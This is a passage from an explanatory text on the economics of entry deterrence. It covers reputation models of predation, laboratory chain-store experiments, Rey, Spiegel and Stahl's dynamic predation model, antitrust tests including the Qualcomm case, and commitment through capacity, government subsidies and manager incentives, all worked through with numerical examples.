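(dq/q) / (dp/p) = b / (a(1 − b)).

Integrating gives q = k·p^(b/(a(1 − b))), where k is a constant. Both reputations must reach 1 at the same moment, which makes k equal to 1. To see why, suppose p reached 1 first. An ordinary entrant would then be certain that it could not win and would leave at once. But an ordinary incumbent, knowing this was about to happen, would not have given in just before. The two reputations therefore rise together along the curve

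q = p^(b/(a(1 − b))).

With a = 2 and b = 1/2, the exponent is 1/2, so the entrant's reputation is the square root of the incumbent's. Suppose the contest has 100 months to run and the firms start on the curve with p = 0.04 and q = 0.20.

| Months left | Probability that the incumbent is tough | Probability that the entrant is tough | Chance that the fight is still going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 100% |
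| 50 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 35% |
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |

Half of these fights end within 37 months. Any ordinary firm has given in by the time four months are left, so if a fight is still going then, both firms are tough and each knows the other is. On the curve, an ordinary firm earns nothing on average, as in the mixed equilibrium of the simple war of attrition.

Firms whose starting reputations are not on the curve may avoid the fight. If p is 0.04 but q is only 0.05, an ordinary entrant often stays out from the beginning. The entrant comes in with a probability of 0.05/0.20, or one quarter, and entering raises its reputation to 0.20. The incumbent thus has a 75 per cent chance of keeping the market without a fight. If q is instead 0.50, the entrant has the advantage, and the incumbent gives in immediately with a probability of 84 per cent.

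The exponent is the entrant's ratio of prize to running loss, b/(1 − b), divided by the incumbent's ratio, a. With a = 2 and b = 1/2, the incumbent stands to win twice as much as the entrant for each unit lost, so if both firms have a reputation of 0.10, the entrant gives in at once about 68 per cent of the time. The incumbent's advantage is far larger in the entry example, because the entrant would gain only 50 from accommodation and lose 350 in a fight. Against an incumbent with a reputation of 0.001, the entrant would need a reputation of about 0.45 to compete on even terms.

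Milgrom and Roberts think this model comes close to what happened between Folger's and Maxwell House. The model applies only where both firms expect to meet many times. Kreps and Wilson also examined a series of entrants that all have the same payoffs and each play only once. The first entrant then has little to gain from bluffing, so an ordinary one nearly always stays out.

### Does the result depend on the type assumed?

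Kreps and Wilson themselves raised the obvious objection that the tough incumbent is a convenient invention. They suspected, but had not proved, that an analyst could obtain almost any outcome by choosing the right small doubt, and they accepted that there is no basis in game theory for choosing one doubt over another. The type of incumbent matters because if the only unusual incumbent that entrants could imagine always accommodated, nobody would expect a fight in the last town, and Selten's argument would still hold.

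Milgrom and Roberts answer part of this objection. In their model, every incumbent that is free to choose would lose by fighting in a single market, but the size of the loss varies continuously and only the incumbent knows it. Entrants also allow a small chance that the incumbent always fights and another small chance that it always accommodates. The model has only one equilibrium in which every firm acts rationally at each point. In that equilibrium, an incumbent fights early entrants if its loss from fighting is small enough, and the largest loss it will accept rises with the number of markets remaining. When many markets remain, this maximum does not depend on how small the two chances are.

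Entrants' alternatives vary too, and some are so poor that the firm enters even if it is certain of a fight. Fights therefore occur early on, whereas Kreps and Wilson's early entrants all stay out. Suppose the incumbent values next period's profit at 0.9 of this period's. If 20 per cent of entrants would enter regardless, then in a long series of markets it pays to fight as long as a fight costs less than 2.6 times the gain from keeping one entrant out. If half would enter regardless, the limit falls to about 0.82 times. In the entry example, a fight costs 400 and keeping out an entrant gains 500, a ratio of 0.8, so fighting would only just be worthwhile if half would enter regardless.

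In this model, deterrence can work with more than two types of incumbent and with entrants whose payoffs differ, but entrants must still believe that some incumbents fight regardless of profit. Robert Rosenthal proposed a different approach, in which each player assigns probabilities to what others will do later and chooses the best action given those probabilities. Kreps and Wilson replied that this required arbitrary assumptions about the entrants' behaviour, but admitted that their own assumptions about the entrants' information were also arbitrary.

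### Laboratory chain stores

Experimenters can set the players' types themselves. In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had one incumbent face eight entrants in turn. Ordinary incumbents frequently fought the early entrants. They did so even in sessions where the experimenters had created no tough incumbents, which is hard to reconcile with backward induction. But the results also contradicted several detailed predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model.

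Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, used the same payoffs with subjects recruited through a laboratory at Princeton University, and compared games with four and eight entrants. One incumbent in three was tough. An ordinary incumbent earned 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 if it accommodated and 70 if it fought. Compared with accommodating, it therefore gained 140 points by deterring entry and lost 90 by fighting, so a is 140/90, or about 1.56. An indifferent entrant should stay out with a probability of 1/a, or 64 per cent.

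| Against the first entrant | Four entrants | Eight entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Entry, predicted | 36% | 0% |
| Entry, observed | More than 80% | About the same |
| Ordinary incumbents that fight, predicted | Some | All |
| Ordinary incumbents that fight, observed | Fewer than half | Fewer still, by 24 percentage points |

The comparison in the last row is the strongest evidence against the theory, because a longer series of entrants should make a reputation more valuable. Some subjects chose 160 over 70 every time and said afterwards that this earned the most points. Others learned to fight early as they repeated the game. But even in the fourth and last repetition, about half the ordinary incumbents with eight entrants accommodated the first one.

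Reputation had an effect, though later than the theory predicts. As long as the incumbent had not accommodated anyone, entry fell after the first round and levelled off from the third entrant on. Entrants that had seen an incumbent back down were significantly more likely to challenge it. Ordinary incumbents also kept fighting until the second-to-last entrant, when they had little left to gain. A taste for fighting doesn't explain this, because in a follow-up experiment with only one entrant, ordinary incumbents chose to fight just 8 per cent of the time. In Kreps and Wilson's model, early entrants foresee a fight, whereas most of Tingley and Walter's subjects entered at first and stayed out only after they had seen someone fight. Entering at first was sensible because many incumbents gave way.

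*An experimental investigation of market entry problems*, a dissertation that tested Selten's chain-store game, found even weaker deterrence. Entrants came in on 459 of 550 occasions, or 83 per cent. Some incumbents tried to deter them, mostly without success. The dissertation suggests that deterrence might work with more entrants or higher payoffs, but in Tingley and Walter's experiment, raising the number of entrants from four to eight did not make deterrence work.

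It also matters whether an incumbent faces one rival repeatedly or a series of strangers. The two cases have the same equilibrium in Kreps and Wilson's model when there is doubt only about the incumbent. But *Information value and externalities in reputation building* (Bolton, Ockenfels and Ebeling, 2011) found that long-run rivals challenged incumbents significantly more often than strangers did. A likely reason is that a firm that tests an incumbent and finds it weak can use the discovery only if it will meet that incumbent again.

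In all these games, the incumbent chooses between two actions, while a real firm can choose any price. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) argue that this simplification severely limits how far Jung and colleagues' results apply to actual markets.

Camerer and Weigelt (1988) tested the theory further with a lending game of the same structure in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*. A borrower asked eight lenders in turn for a loan. Most borrowers gained by defaulting, but there was a small, known chance that a borrower preferred to repay. In theory, a borrower that would rather default should repay early on to protect its reputation, as an incumbent should fight early on to protect its own. Subjects behaved roughly as the theory predicts if we assume they came to the laboratory believing that about 17 per cent of the borrowers with a reason to default would repay anyway,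 a belief called a "homemade prior". Such beliefs could also explain why Jung and colleagues saw incumbents fight even when none of them were tough.

Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, repeated the lending experiment with the same payoffs and obtained similar results. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed, but not in the direction the theory predicts, and homemade priors could not explain the change. The chain-store model also makes a counterintuitive prediction about payoffs. If a rises, so that keeping entrants out is worth more, an ordinary incumbent that is randomising should fight as often as before, and indifferent entrants should stay out less often, because they stay out with probability 1/a.

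Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, fitted several modified versions of the theory to data from the lending experiments. One allowed for homemade priors. In another, players believed that anyone might act by mistake, so a single lapse did not destroy a reputation. Some versions fitted individual experiments well, but the size of the adjustment they needed varied across designs with no consistent pattern. An assumption about unusual types or mistakes that explains one experiment may therefore predict deterrence poorly in another.

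## When does predation work because it is expected?

The reputation models explain predation by entrants' doubts about what kind of incumbent they face. Some legal scholars thought predation hardly ever made sense. In 1978 Robert Bork called it "a phenomenon that probably does not exist", and in 1981 Frank Easterbrook saw no good reason for courts to take it seriously. *A Dynamic Model of Predation* (Rey, Spiegel and Stahl, 2025) examines their argument. They held that a firm that drives out a rival has to recoup the cost of the fight by charging monopoly prices, but those prices attract new rivals. The firm must then share the market or pay for another fight, so it never makes its money back.

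This argument assumes that new rivals will enter the market. If they expect predation, they may stay out and leave the incumbent with a lasting monopoly. Whether predation is profitable therefore depends on what later entrants expect, and those expectations depend on whether it is profitable.

### A market with no last period

In the model, each period starts in one of two states. In the monopoly state, the incumbent is alone. A potential entrant may appear, and if it does, it decides whether to pay a one-off cost to enter. The incumbent cannot respond until the next period. In the competitive state, an entrant is already in the market. The incumbent chooses whether to fight or accommodate it, and the entrant sees this choice before deciding whether to stay. If it leaves, the next period starts in the monopoly state.

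Real incumbents also take time to respond. American Airlines took about five months to react to a new rival in 1995, and the chipmaker Qualcomm took about nine months in 2009.

Rey and colleagues assume that all firms know each other's payoffs, so there is no doubt about the incumbent's type. They look for Markov perfect equilibria, so the incumbent's record of past fights does not affect what firms do. Selten's backward induction does not apply because the game has no last period.

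Suppose the firms earn the following in each period.

| | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent is alone | 100 | – |
| Incumbent accommodates, entrant stays | 60 | 20 |
| Incumbent fights, entrant stays | 20 | −10 |
| Incumbent fights, entrant leaves | 20 | 0 |

Entry costs 100, and a potential entrant appears in half of all monopoly periods. The discount factor is 0.9, so firms value profit next period at 0.9 times the same profit now. An income of 1 per period, starting next period and continuing forever, is therefore worth 9 today.

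The cost–benefit ratio of predation is the profit the incumbent gives up by fighting for one period instead of sharing the market, divided by the extra profit it earns by having the market to itself for one period instead of sharing it. Here the ratio is (60 − 20)/(100 − 60), or 1.

Suppose first that everyone expects accommodation. An entrant then earns 20 a period forever, worth 200, so it gains 100 after paying the entry cost. If the incumbent unexpectedly fights, the entrant loses 10 by staying but expects future profits worth 180. It therefore stays, and the incumbent gives up 40 without driving it out.

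Even if the entrant left, the fight would lose money. The incumbent has a 0.5 chance of being alone in the next period, a 0.25 chance of still being alone in the one after, and so on. After discounting, these chances are worth 0.45 + 0.45² + …, or about 0.82 periods of monopoly. Each period of monopoly adds 40 to the incumbent's profit, so the fight brings in about 33 and costs 40. Bork and Easterbrook's argument is correct in this case.

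Now suppose everyone expects the incumbent to fight. An entrant would earn 20 in its first period, leave when the fight began, and lose 80 overall, so it stays out. If one entered anyway, the incumbent would give up 40 to fight it and then earn an extra 40 in every later period, worth 360. The incumbent would therefore fight, as everyone expected.

The entrant may stay out or the incumbent may accommodate it, and both outcomes are equilibria with the same firms, costs and customers. As in chicken, one firm yields because it expects the other to be aggressive. An entrant that gains 100 if the incumbent accommodates it and loses 80 if the incumbent fights will enter only if it believes the probability of a fight is below 100/180, or about 0.56.

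The sceptics' argument fails in the equilibrium with fighting because potential entrants stay out. Even if one appeared in every period, the incumbent would keep its monopoly.

### Three possible outcomes

If one period's profit covers the entry cost, the threat of a fight no longer keeps entrants out. Rey and colleagues call the result recurrent predation. Each entrant comes in, earns a profit before the incumbent can respond, and leaves when the fight starts. The table gives the conditions for all three outcomes and the numbers for the example.

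| Outcome | What happens | When it is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | The first entrant comes in and stays | The cost–benefit ratio is at least 0.82, or the entrant earns at least 1.11 a period by sharing |
| Recurrent predation | Entrants come in for one period, then leave when the incumbent fights | The ratio is at most 0.82, and one period's profit covers the entry cost |
| Monopolisation | Nobody enters | The ratio is at most 9, and one period's profit is no more than the entry cost |

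If δ is the discount factor and β is the probability that a potential entrant appears, the lower threshold for the ratio is (1 − β)δ/(1 − (1 − β)δ) and the upper one is δ/(1 − δ). An entrant would endure one period of fighting only if its profit from sharing were at least 1.11, which is its loss of 10 multiplied by (1 − δ)/δ.

Expectations do not always matter. If the incumbent would lose more than 300 in a period of fighting, the ratio would be above 9 and the incumbent would always accommodate. If instead fighting cost the incumbent 30 and an entrant lost 200 by staying, only monopolisation would remain. Entrants would leave as soon as a fight began, and the incumbent would gain from fighting even if new entrants later replaced them.

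Recurrent predation can occur in the market from the earlier entry example. The incumbent earns 900 a period alone and 400 as a Cournot competitor. It fights by selling 60 units, which brings the price down to unit cost and its own profit to zero. Suppose an entrant pays 350 to enter and 10 for each period it operates. It makes 390 in its first period, so it gains 40 even if it then leaves. The incumbent's cost–benefit ratio is 400/500, or 0.8, just low enough to make fighting worthwhile.

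The incumbent gains very little from these repeated fights. Starting alone, it can expect profits worth about 4,483 if it fights every entrant and 4,455 if it accommodates the first. If the chance of a new entrant rose from 0.50 to 0.51, fighting would no longer pay. So the sceptics are nearly right about markets where entry is cheap and entrants are common.

Rey and colleagues cite Fiona Scott Morton's study of British shipping cartels as an example of recurrent predation. Scott Morton found 14 cases in which entry set off predatory pricing, and the entrant left in six of them. These cases fit the model only partly, because in its predatory equilibria every entrant leaves at once.

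### Why the incumbent prefers to be feared

In the example with an entry cost of 100, an incumbent that starts alone expects profits worth 1,000 under monopolisation and about 636 under accommodation. Once an entrant is in the market, these profits fall to 920 and 600. The incumbent therefore prefers the predatory equilibrium even when it has to pay for a fight.

This is true whenever both kinds of equilibrium exist. An incumbent that everyone expects to fight could still accommodate every entrant and earn at least as much as in the accommodation equilibrium. If it fights instead, fighting must earn more.

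When comparing legal rules, Rey and colleagues assume that firms play the equilibrium the incumbent likes best. They suggest that this equilibrium may be the obvious one because the incumbent moves first in each competitive period. They also cite a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, in which players chose the first mover's preferred outcome 90 per cent of the time. That is limited support, because an entrant has already committed itself by the time the incumbent chooses whether to fight. But the assumption is also meant to give predation its widest scope, so that the rules face a hard test.

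### Fighting that also lowers costs

A low price can hurt a rival and also make the firm that charges it more efficient. In a model that Luis Cabral and Michael Riordan published in 1994, two firms compete for one buyer in each period, and the winner's future costs fall because it gains experience. Once one firm is far enough ahead, the other leaves. Both firms anticipate this, so they offer lower prices from the start.

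Suppose two firms compete for two orders, one after the other. Each firm can fill the first at a cost of 50, and the firm that wins it can fill the second for 40. If both firms expect the loser to stay in the market, they expect the winner to take the second order at a price of 50, the loser's cost, and make a profit of 10. Each firm is therefore willing to lose up to 10 on the first order, and competition brings its price down to 40.

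Now suppose both expect the loser to leave, and the second buyer would pay up to 80. The winner will make 40 on the second order, so competition drives the price of the first down to 10. The loser earns nothing whether it stays or leaves, so either expectation can be correct.

| | First order | Second order | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect the loser to stay | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Both expect the loser to leave | 10 | 80 | 90 |

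The first price is below cost in both cases. When the loser stays, the discount of 10 reflects only the value of lower costs. When the loser leaves, the discount is 30 larger because the winner can expect a monopoly.

Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014), in *The Economics of Predation*, separate these motives in a more general model in which firms can enter and leave. A firm cuts its price partly to improve its own position (the advantage-building motive) and partly to stop its rival from improving (the advantage-denying motive). Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had both motives when they competed for aircraft orders. Part of each motive comes from the chance that the rival will leave, but Besanko and colleagues find that the line between predation and ordinary competition can be drawn in many places.

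Besanko and colleagues deliberately left out reputation, hidden information and limits on borrowing, all of which make predation easier to explain. Their computations still produced many equilibria in which low prices led to less competition later, without unusual assumptions about costs or demand. These equilibria often existed alongside others with much milder pricing. If firms expect very low prices to drive a rival out, they have a reason to charge them, and the rival is then driven out. They conclude that guiding firms' expectations could be a powerful tool for competition policy.

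When firms had to ignore the predatory motives, the aggressive equilibria tended to disappear. Prices were lower in the long run, but early buyers no longer benefited from firms competing intensely to become the market leader. The table shows the same trade-off. If the loser leaves, the first buyer saves 30 and the second pays 30 more.

### Is a price below cost the right test?

In 1975 Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed that courts treat a price as predatory if it is below average variable cost, the cost per unit of everything that varies with output. American and European law both built on this idea.

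The test can clear an incumbent that keeps every rival out. In the example with monopolisation, the incumbent still makes a profit of 20 when it fights, so its price is above even its average total cost. The test can also condemn a firm that is not trying to exclude anyone, such as the one that sells its first order for 40 to gain experience. And a price below cost may fail to drive out an entrant that expects good profits later.

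American Airlines' contest with Vanguard Airlines is a well-known case of alleged predation with prices above cost. Vanguard began flying between Dallas-Fort Worth and Kansas City at the end of January 1995. That summer American added six daily non-stop flights to the route. It also cut its fares by more than 25 per cent and drove Vanguard off the route, according to the economist Aaron Edlin, whose account Rey and colleagues cite. The US Department of Justice sued American for predatory pricing and lost, because the court found that the fares were above cost.

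Ordinary competition also brings passengers lower fares and more flights, so Vanguard's exit does not prove that American was trying to exclude it. Comparing fares with costs could not settle the question either, because it leaves out how Vanguard expected American to behave in future and whether other airlines stayed away as a result.

Under European law, courts can also consider intent. In its 1991 *AKZO* judgment, the European Court of Justice held that a dominant firm abuses its position if it tries to eliminate a rival by pricing below average variable cost. Prices between average variable cost and average total cost are also abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a rival.

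Qualcomm's dispute with the British company Icera tested this approach. Both made chipsets that connect phones to 3G networks, and Icera began competing in the more advanced ones in October 2008. The European Commission found that from July 2009 Qualcomm sold certain quantities of three chipsets below cost to two important customers, Huawei and ZTE, to eliminate Icera. In 2019 it fined Qualcomm €242 million. This was its first predatory pricing decision since 2003, according to *EU General Court Upholds Qualcomm’s Strategic Predation as Abusive in Landmark Ruling* by Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that had acted for Icera and for Nvidia, which bought Icera.

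According to USAGM, the US government's international broadcasting agency, Qualcomm argued that these chipsets made up only 0.7 per cent of the market, too little to exclude anyone. But targeted discounts can make predation more attractive, because the predator keeps its normal price everywhere else. If the incumbent in the example could drive out an entrant by giving up 10 instead of 40, its cost–benefit ratio would fall from 1 to 0.25. A fight would then be profitable even if every later entrant still entered the market.

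The EU's General Court upheld the decision on 18 September 2024. Clifford Chance's *Qualcomm Case* (2024) reports that the court cut the fine by 1.4 per cent after accepting part of one argument about its size, and rejected all of Qualcomm's other arguments. The court accepted both direct and indirect evidence that Qualcomm meant to eliminate Icera, according to SCL's *General Court largely upholds the fine imposed on Qualcomm* (2024). Qualcomm appealed to the Court of Justice, asking it to set aside the judgment and annul the decision (EUR-Lex, 2025).

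### Who would enter after the fight?

In its 1986 *Matsushita* decision, the US Supreme Court described a consensus that predatory pricing schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". In *Brooke Group* in 1993, it held that a plaintiff must also show that the accused firm had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses from pricing below cost. European law doesn't require this proof, so the Qualcomm case is little help in judging whether fear of a price war kept later entrants away.

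A 2020 report by the US House Judiciary Committee's staff recommended dropping the recoupment requirement and noted that successful cases had fallen sharply since its introduction. The legal scholars Scott Hemphill and Philip Weiser are less pessimistic about the existing law because many cases have survived motions to dismiss.

Rey and colleagues would keep the recoupment test but apply it differently. In the example, a court that assumed new entrants would keep coming would compare a gain of 33 with a cost of 40 and dismiss the case. If it recognised that fear of another fight would keep entrants away, it would compare a gain of 360 with the same cost. To choose between these figures, the court would need to know whether a typical entrant could recover its entry cost before the incumbent responded.

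### Freezing the incumbent's behaviour

Other proposals do not require measuring costs or expectations. Oliver Williamson suggested in 1977 that a dominant firm should be barred from raising its output above its pre-entry level for 12 to 18 months after a rival enters. Edlin proposed in 2002 freezing a monopolist's prices for a similar period if an entrant undercuts it by 20 per cent. Under William Baumol's 1979 rule, an incumbent may cut its price to fight a rival, but must keep it low more or less permanently after the rival leaves.

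In the example with monopolisation, if the incumbent must keep accommodating for six periods after the period of entry, an entrant earns 20 in each of seven periods. This is worth about 104 after discounting, which covers the entry cost of 100 even if a fight follows. Entrants therefore enter whatever they expect the incumbent to do later. Because they would keep entering, fighting is no longer profitable, and the incumbent accommodates them even after the six periods end.

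Baumol's rule can instead make fighting unprofitable for the incumbent. If the incumbent must keep its low price for six periods after the entrant leaves, it gives up 40 in each of seven periods, a discounted cost of about 209. The monopoly that follows adds profits worth only about 191. The incumbent would then lose by fighting even if this deterred every later entrant, so entrants have no reason to expect a fight. With a freeze of only five periods, fighting would still be profitable.

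### When a ban hurts buyers

A complete ban on predation helps buyers if nobody would challenge the monopoly without it. The ban can hurt them if entrants would keep coming anyway, because buyers would lose the low prices they get during each price war.

In the recurrent predation example, the market spends a third of its time under monopoly, a third with a new entrant and a third in a price war. If predation is banned, the first entrant stays permanently. The table uses the demand from the entry example and subtracts the cost of repeated entry from total surplus.

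| | Consumer surplus per period | Total surplus per period |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 450 | 1,350 |
| New entrant | 800 | 1,240 |
| Fight | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| **Average with recurrent predation** | **1,017** | **1,463** |
| **With a ban** | **800** | **1,590** |

The ban costs consumers 217 a period but raises total surplus by 127, mainly because firms no longer pay the entry cost repeatedly. Whether the ban is desirable therefore depends on how much weight the law gives to profits. Rey and colleagues note that competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union focus on consumers, while those in Canada and Norway give equal weight to profits.

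Where fights benefit society, Rey and colleagues suggest using Baumol's rule to prolong them, as long as the incumbent still finds them worthwhile. The rule can't do that here, because a price freeze of even one period would make the incumbent stop fighting. The argument for allowing fights also depends on the incumbent fighting with low prices, since buyers gain much less from an advertising campaign.

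Edlin, Roux, Schmutzler and Thöni compared these rules in a 2019 laboratory experiment, which Rey and colleagues summarise. An incumbent and a higher-cost entrant interacted over four periods. A ban on pricing below cost had little effect, because the incumbent could undercut the entrant without pricing below its own cost. Edlin's and Baumol's rules both encouraged entry.

Edlin's rule also led incumbents to charge less before anyone entered, since they could not cut their prices by more than 20 per cent afterwards. The model misses this effect because its incumbent makes no decision until a rival enters. Consumers did best under Edlin's rule and almost as well under Baumol's. But total surplus was lowest under Edlin's rule, because entry duplicated fixed costs and moved some production to the less efficient firm.

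## How can a firm commit itself so that its rival yields?

Baumol's rule restricts an incumbent's choices to protect entrants, but a firm can also gain by restricting its own. In 1960 Thomas Schelling pointed out that a player in a conflict may do better with fewer options, because the rival then has to adapt to the ones that remain. In the drivers' version of chicken, one driver could pull off the steering wheel and throw it out of the window. If the other driver sees this, their only sensible choice is to swerve.

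Economists call such a step a commitment. In the entry example, A can commit itself by spending part of the entry cost early. Suppose A pays 250 for machinery that has no other use. Once it has done so, entering costs only another 350, so A gains 50 by entering if B enters too and 550 if B does not. A therefore enters whatever it expects B to do, and B stays out. A spends no more in total than it would have spent anyway, and it earns the full 300.

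Bagwell and Wolinsky note that commitments work through durable decisions that rivals can observe before they compete. In the example, B must learn about the machinery before choosing whether to enter. The purchase must also be costly to reverse. If A could resell the machinery for 100, it would lose only 150 by pulling out, less than the 200 it would lose if both firms entered, so B might still make A yield. Finally, the purchase must change what A will later want to do. Spending 250 on a launch party would be visible and irreversible, but A would still have to pay 600 to enter.

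B can buy machinery too. If both firms buy at the same time, both enter and each loses 200, so the decision to commit is itself an earlier game of chicken. Each firm therefore has a reason to buy first. In *The timing and location of entry in growing markets*, Bollinger, Doraszelski and colleagues (2024) model firms that choose when and where to enter. They find that the threat of pre-emption leads firms to enter too early and dissipates rents. Their data on petrol stations, restaurants and hotels in isolated markets fit the model.

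### Capacity built in advance

In early theories of entry deterrence, an incumbent charged less than a monopolist normally would, and a potential entrant stayed out because it expected the low price to last. But the incumbent has no reason to keep that price once a rival has entered. Michael Spence proposed in 1977 that the incumbent builds a large factory instead, since the factory will still be there after entry. He assumed that the incumbent would then run it at full capacity. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Dixit examined how much the incumbent would want to produce after entry.

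Suppose that in the entry example, 30 of each unit's cost is for capacity and the rest is for labour and materials. A is the incumbent and has already built its factory, so the 30 is sunk for A but not for B. This raises A's best reply from (60 − q_B)/2 to (90 − q_B)/2 for any output within its capacity. B's best reply is still (60 − q_A)/2. Each firm's output is the best reply to the other's when A makes 40 units and B makes 10, so A won't want to make more than 40 after entry, however large its factory is.

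| A's capacity | A's output if B enters | B's output | B's profit before its entry cost | A's profit if B stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 800 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 | 225 | 900 |
| 36 | 36 | 12 | 144 | 864 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 800 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 525 |

If entry costs B 350, the 30 units of capacity that A would build as a monopolist are enough to keep B out. If entry costs 150, A has to build 36 units. This lowers A's profit from 900 to 864, but A would earn only 450 if it built 30 and let B in.

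If entry costs only 80, A cannot keep B out. A could build 50 units of capacity and threaten to use them all, which would leave B with a profit of 25 before its entry cost. But once B had entered, A would earn more by making 40 units, so B can expect 100 before its entry cost and should enter. Spence's theory relied on threats of this kind.

The limit of 40 depends on how much of A's cost is sunk. If capacity cost 15 a unit, with the total unit cost unchanged, A would make at most 30 units after entry. If A could resell its capacity for what it paid, it would make only the Cournot output of 20.

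In Dixit's model, unlike in Spence's, the incumbent does not build capacity that it leaves idle. This difference depends partly on the assumption that firms compete in outputs. In *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues, 2000), firms choose capacities in turn and then compete in price, and the incumbent may hold idle capacity.

Capacity can also help the entrant. Bagwell and Ramey (1996), in *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, add fixed costs that a firm can avoid by closing, so after entry the firms may have to choose whether to stay or leave. An entrant that has built a large factory has wasted its money unless it stays and the incumbent leaves. If the incumbent infers from the factory that the entrant expects this outcome, it should leave. To avoid being driven out this way, the incumbent typically has to build less capacity than it otherwise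 would. This result depends on the incumbent inferring the entrant's intentions from its spending, whereas Dixit's depends only on costs.

### When an incumbent would rather withdraw

An incumbent might try to keep rivals out by selling every variety of a product. In *Credible Spatial Preemption*, Judd (1985) argues that this often fails because the incumbent will want to withdraw a variety once a rival starts selling it.

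Suppose A sells tea and coffee. Production costs nothing, and sales of each drink are 60 minus its price plus half the price of the other. A charges 60 for each and earns 3,600 in all. B then enters with identical coffee.

| After B enters | Price of coffee | A's profit | B's profit before its entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps selling coffee | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| A withdraws its coffee | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

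If A keeps selling coffee, competition drives the price of coffee to zero. Cheap coffee also takes customers from A's tea, which then earns 900. If A withdraws its coffee, B can charge 40 and A's tea earns 1,600. A therefore withdraws. B expects this, so it enters as long as its entry cost is below 1,600.

If A could not withdraw, even a tiny entry cost would keep B out and A would keep its 3,600. An exit cost above 700 would have the same effect, because A would then rather stay and fight. A would therefore be better off if exit were expensive. Judd finds that a monopoly is less likely to last if exit is cheap, the varieties are close substitutes, or competition between sellers of the same variety is intense.

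An incumbent that can withdraw after a rival enters can sometimes still deter entry. Murooka (2010), in *Credible Spatial Preemption Revisited in Entry-Exit Game*, studies shops around a circle and finds that an incumbent can deter entry at some levels of entry cost if it can build at least five shops. If a rival entered, the incumbent would keep at least two of them open.

### Subsidies from governments

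A government can make the commitment for a firm. Suppose A and B come from different countries and sell all their output in a third country, so neither government has to consider its own consumers. A's government offers A 250 if it enters. A then earns 50 if both firms enter and 550 if it enters alone, so it enters whatever it expects B to do, and B stays out. A's country gains 300 after subtracting the subsidy.

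If B's government offers the same subsidy, both firms enter and each loses 200 before the subsidy. The subsidy of 250 leaves each firm with a profit of 50, but the firm and its government together still lose 200. The two governments are therefore in a game of chicken with the same M and L as the firms.

The economist Paul Krugman made this argument famous in 1987 with a table of invented profits for Boeing and Airbus.

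| | Airbus produces | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing produces** | −5, −5 | 100, 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |

In Krugman's example, Boeing has a head start, so without a subsidy Boeing produces and Airbus stays out. A European subsidy of 10 gives Airbus a profit of 5 even if Boeing also produces. Boeing then stays out, and Airbus earns 110.

Such a large return on a small subsidy depends on the government knowing the rival's payoffs. Suppose B's entry cost in the entry example is 350 instead of 600. B would enter even against a subsidised rival, and A's government would have paid 250 for a profit of 50. Krugman himself doubted that governments could obtain such information and resist lobbying well enough to do better than free trade. Subsidising one industry can also draw skilled workers away from industries that would have used them better.

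James Brander and Barbara Spencer had made a related argument in 1985 about two exporters that are already in the market. The exporters compete by choosing how much to produce, so a subsidy on each unit one firm sells makes its rival produce less. Bagwell and Wolinsky work through an example in which both governments choose their subsidies at the same time. With the demand used here, each chooses a subsidy of 12 per unit. The table shows what each country earns after subtracting the cost of the subsidy.

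| | B's country pays nothing | B's country pays 12 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| **A's country pays nothing** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **A's country pays 12 a unit** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

Each country does better by paying the subsidy whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma rather than chicken. When both pay it, each firm makes 24 units instead of 20 and its profit rises from 400 to 576, but its country earns only 288 after the subsidy is subtracted. The firms therefore have good reason to lobby for subsidies that make both countries worse off.

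Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that the advice reverses if the firms compete in prices. Suppose the firms sell two competing products, one each, with the same demand as tea and coffee. Each government would then tax its own firm by about 5.5 a unit, raising prices from 40 to about 44 and each country's profit from 1,600 to about 1,666.

Evidence from the aircraft market suggests that buyers benefited from subsidies. Irwin and Pavcnik (2001), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, estimate that prices rose by about 3.7 per cent after the United States and Europe agreed in 1992 to limit subsidies. A 5 per cent rise in the manufacturers' marginal costs would be expected to have the same effect.

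The agreement did not end the dispute. In 2004 each side brought a case against the other at the World Trade Organization, which eventually authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of goods and European tariffs on $4 billion (Air Freight News). In 2021 both sides suspended the tariffs for five years, and the European Commission extended its suspension in July 2026 (MLex's *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute*, 2026). In October the US trade representative said that a €3 billion European Investment Bank loan to Airbus put the truce at risk, a claim that the EU rejected (Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk*, 2026).

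### Managers paid for sales

A firm's owners can get the effect of a government subsidy through the way they pay their manager. John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, showed that owners may earn more profit by hiring a manager who pursues more than profit alone. If A's manager receives a bonus based on sales as well as profit, the manager will produce more than a profit-maximiser would. B expects this and cuts its own output.

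If the bonus leads A's manager to value each unit sold as if it earned an extra 12, the payoffs are the same as in the last table. Before the manager's pay, A's owners earn 448 instead of 400 if B's manager cares only about profit. But B's owners have the same incentive, and if both firms pay a sales bonus, each earns 288. As with the subsidies, the commitment helps a firm that makes it alone but leaves both worse off if both make it. Similarly, if both firms in the entry example hired managers who were determined to enter, both would enter and each would lose 200.

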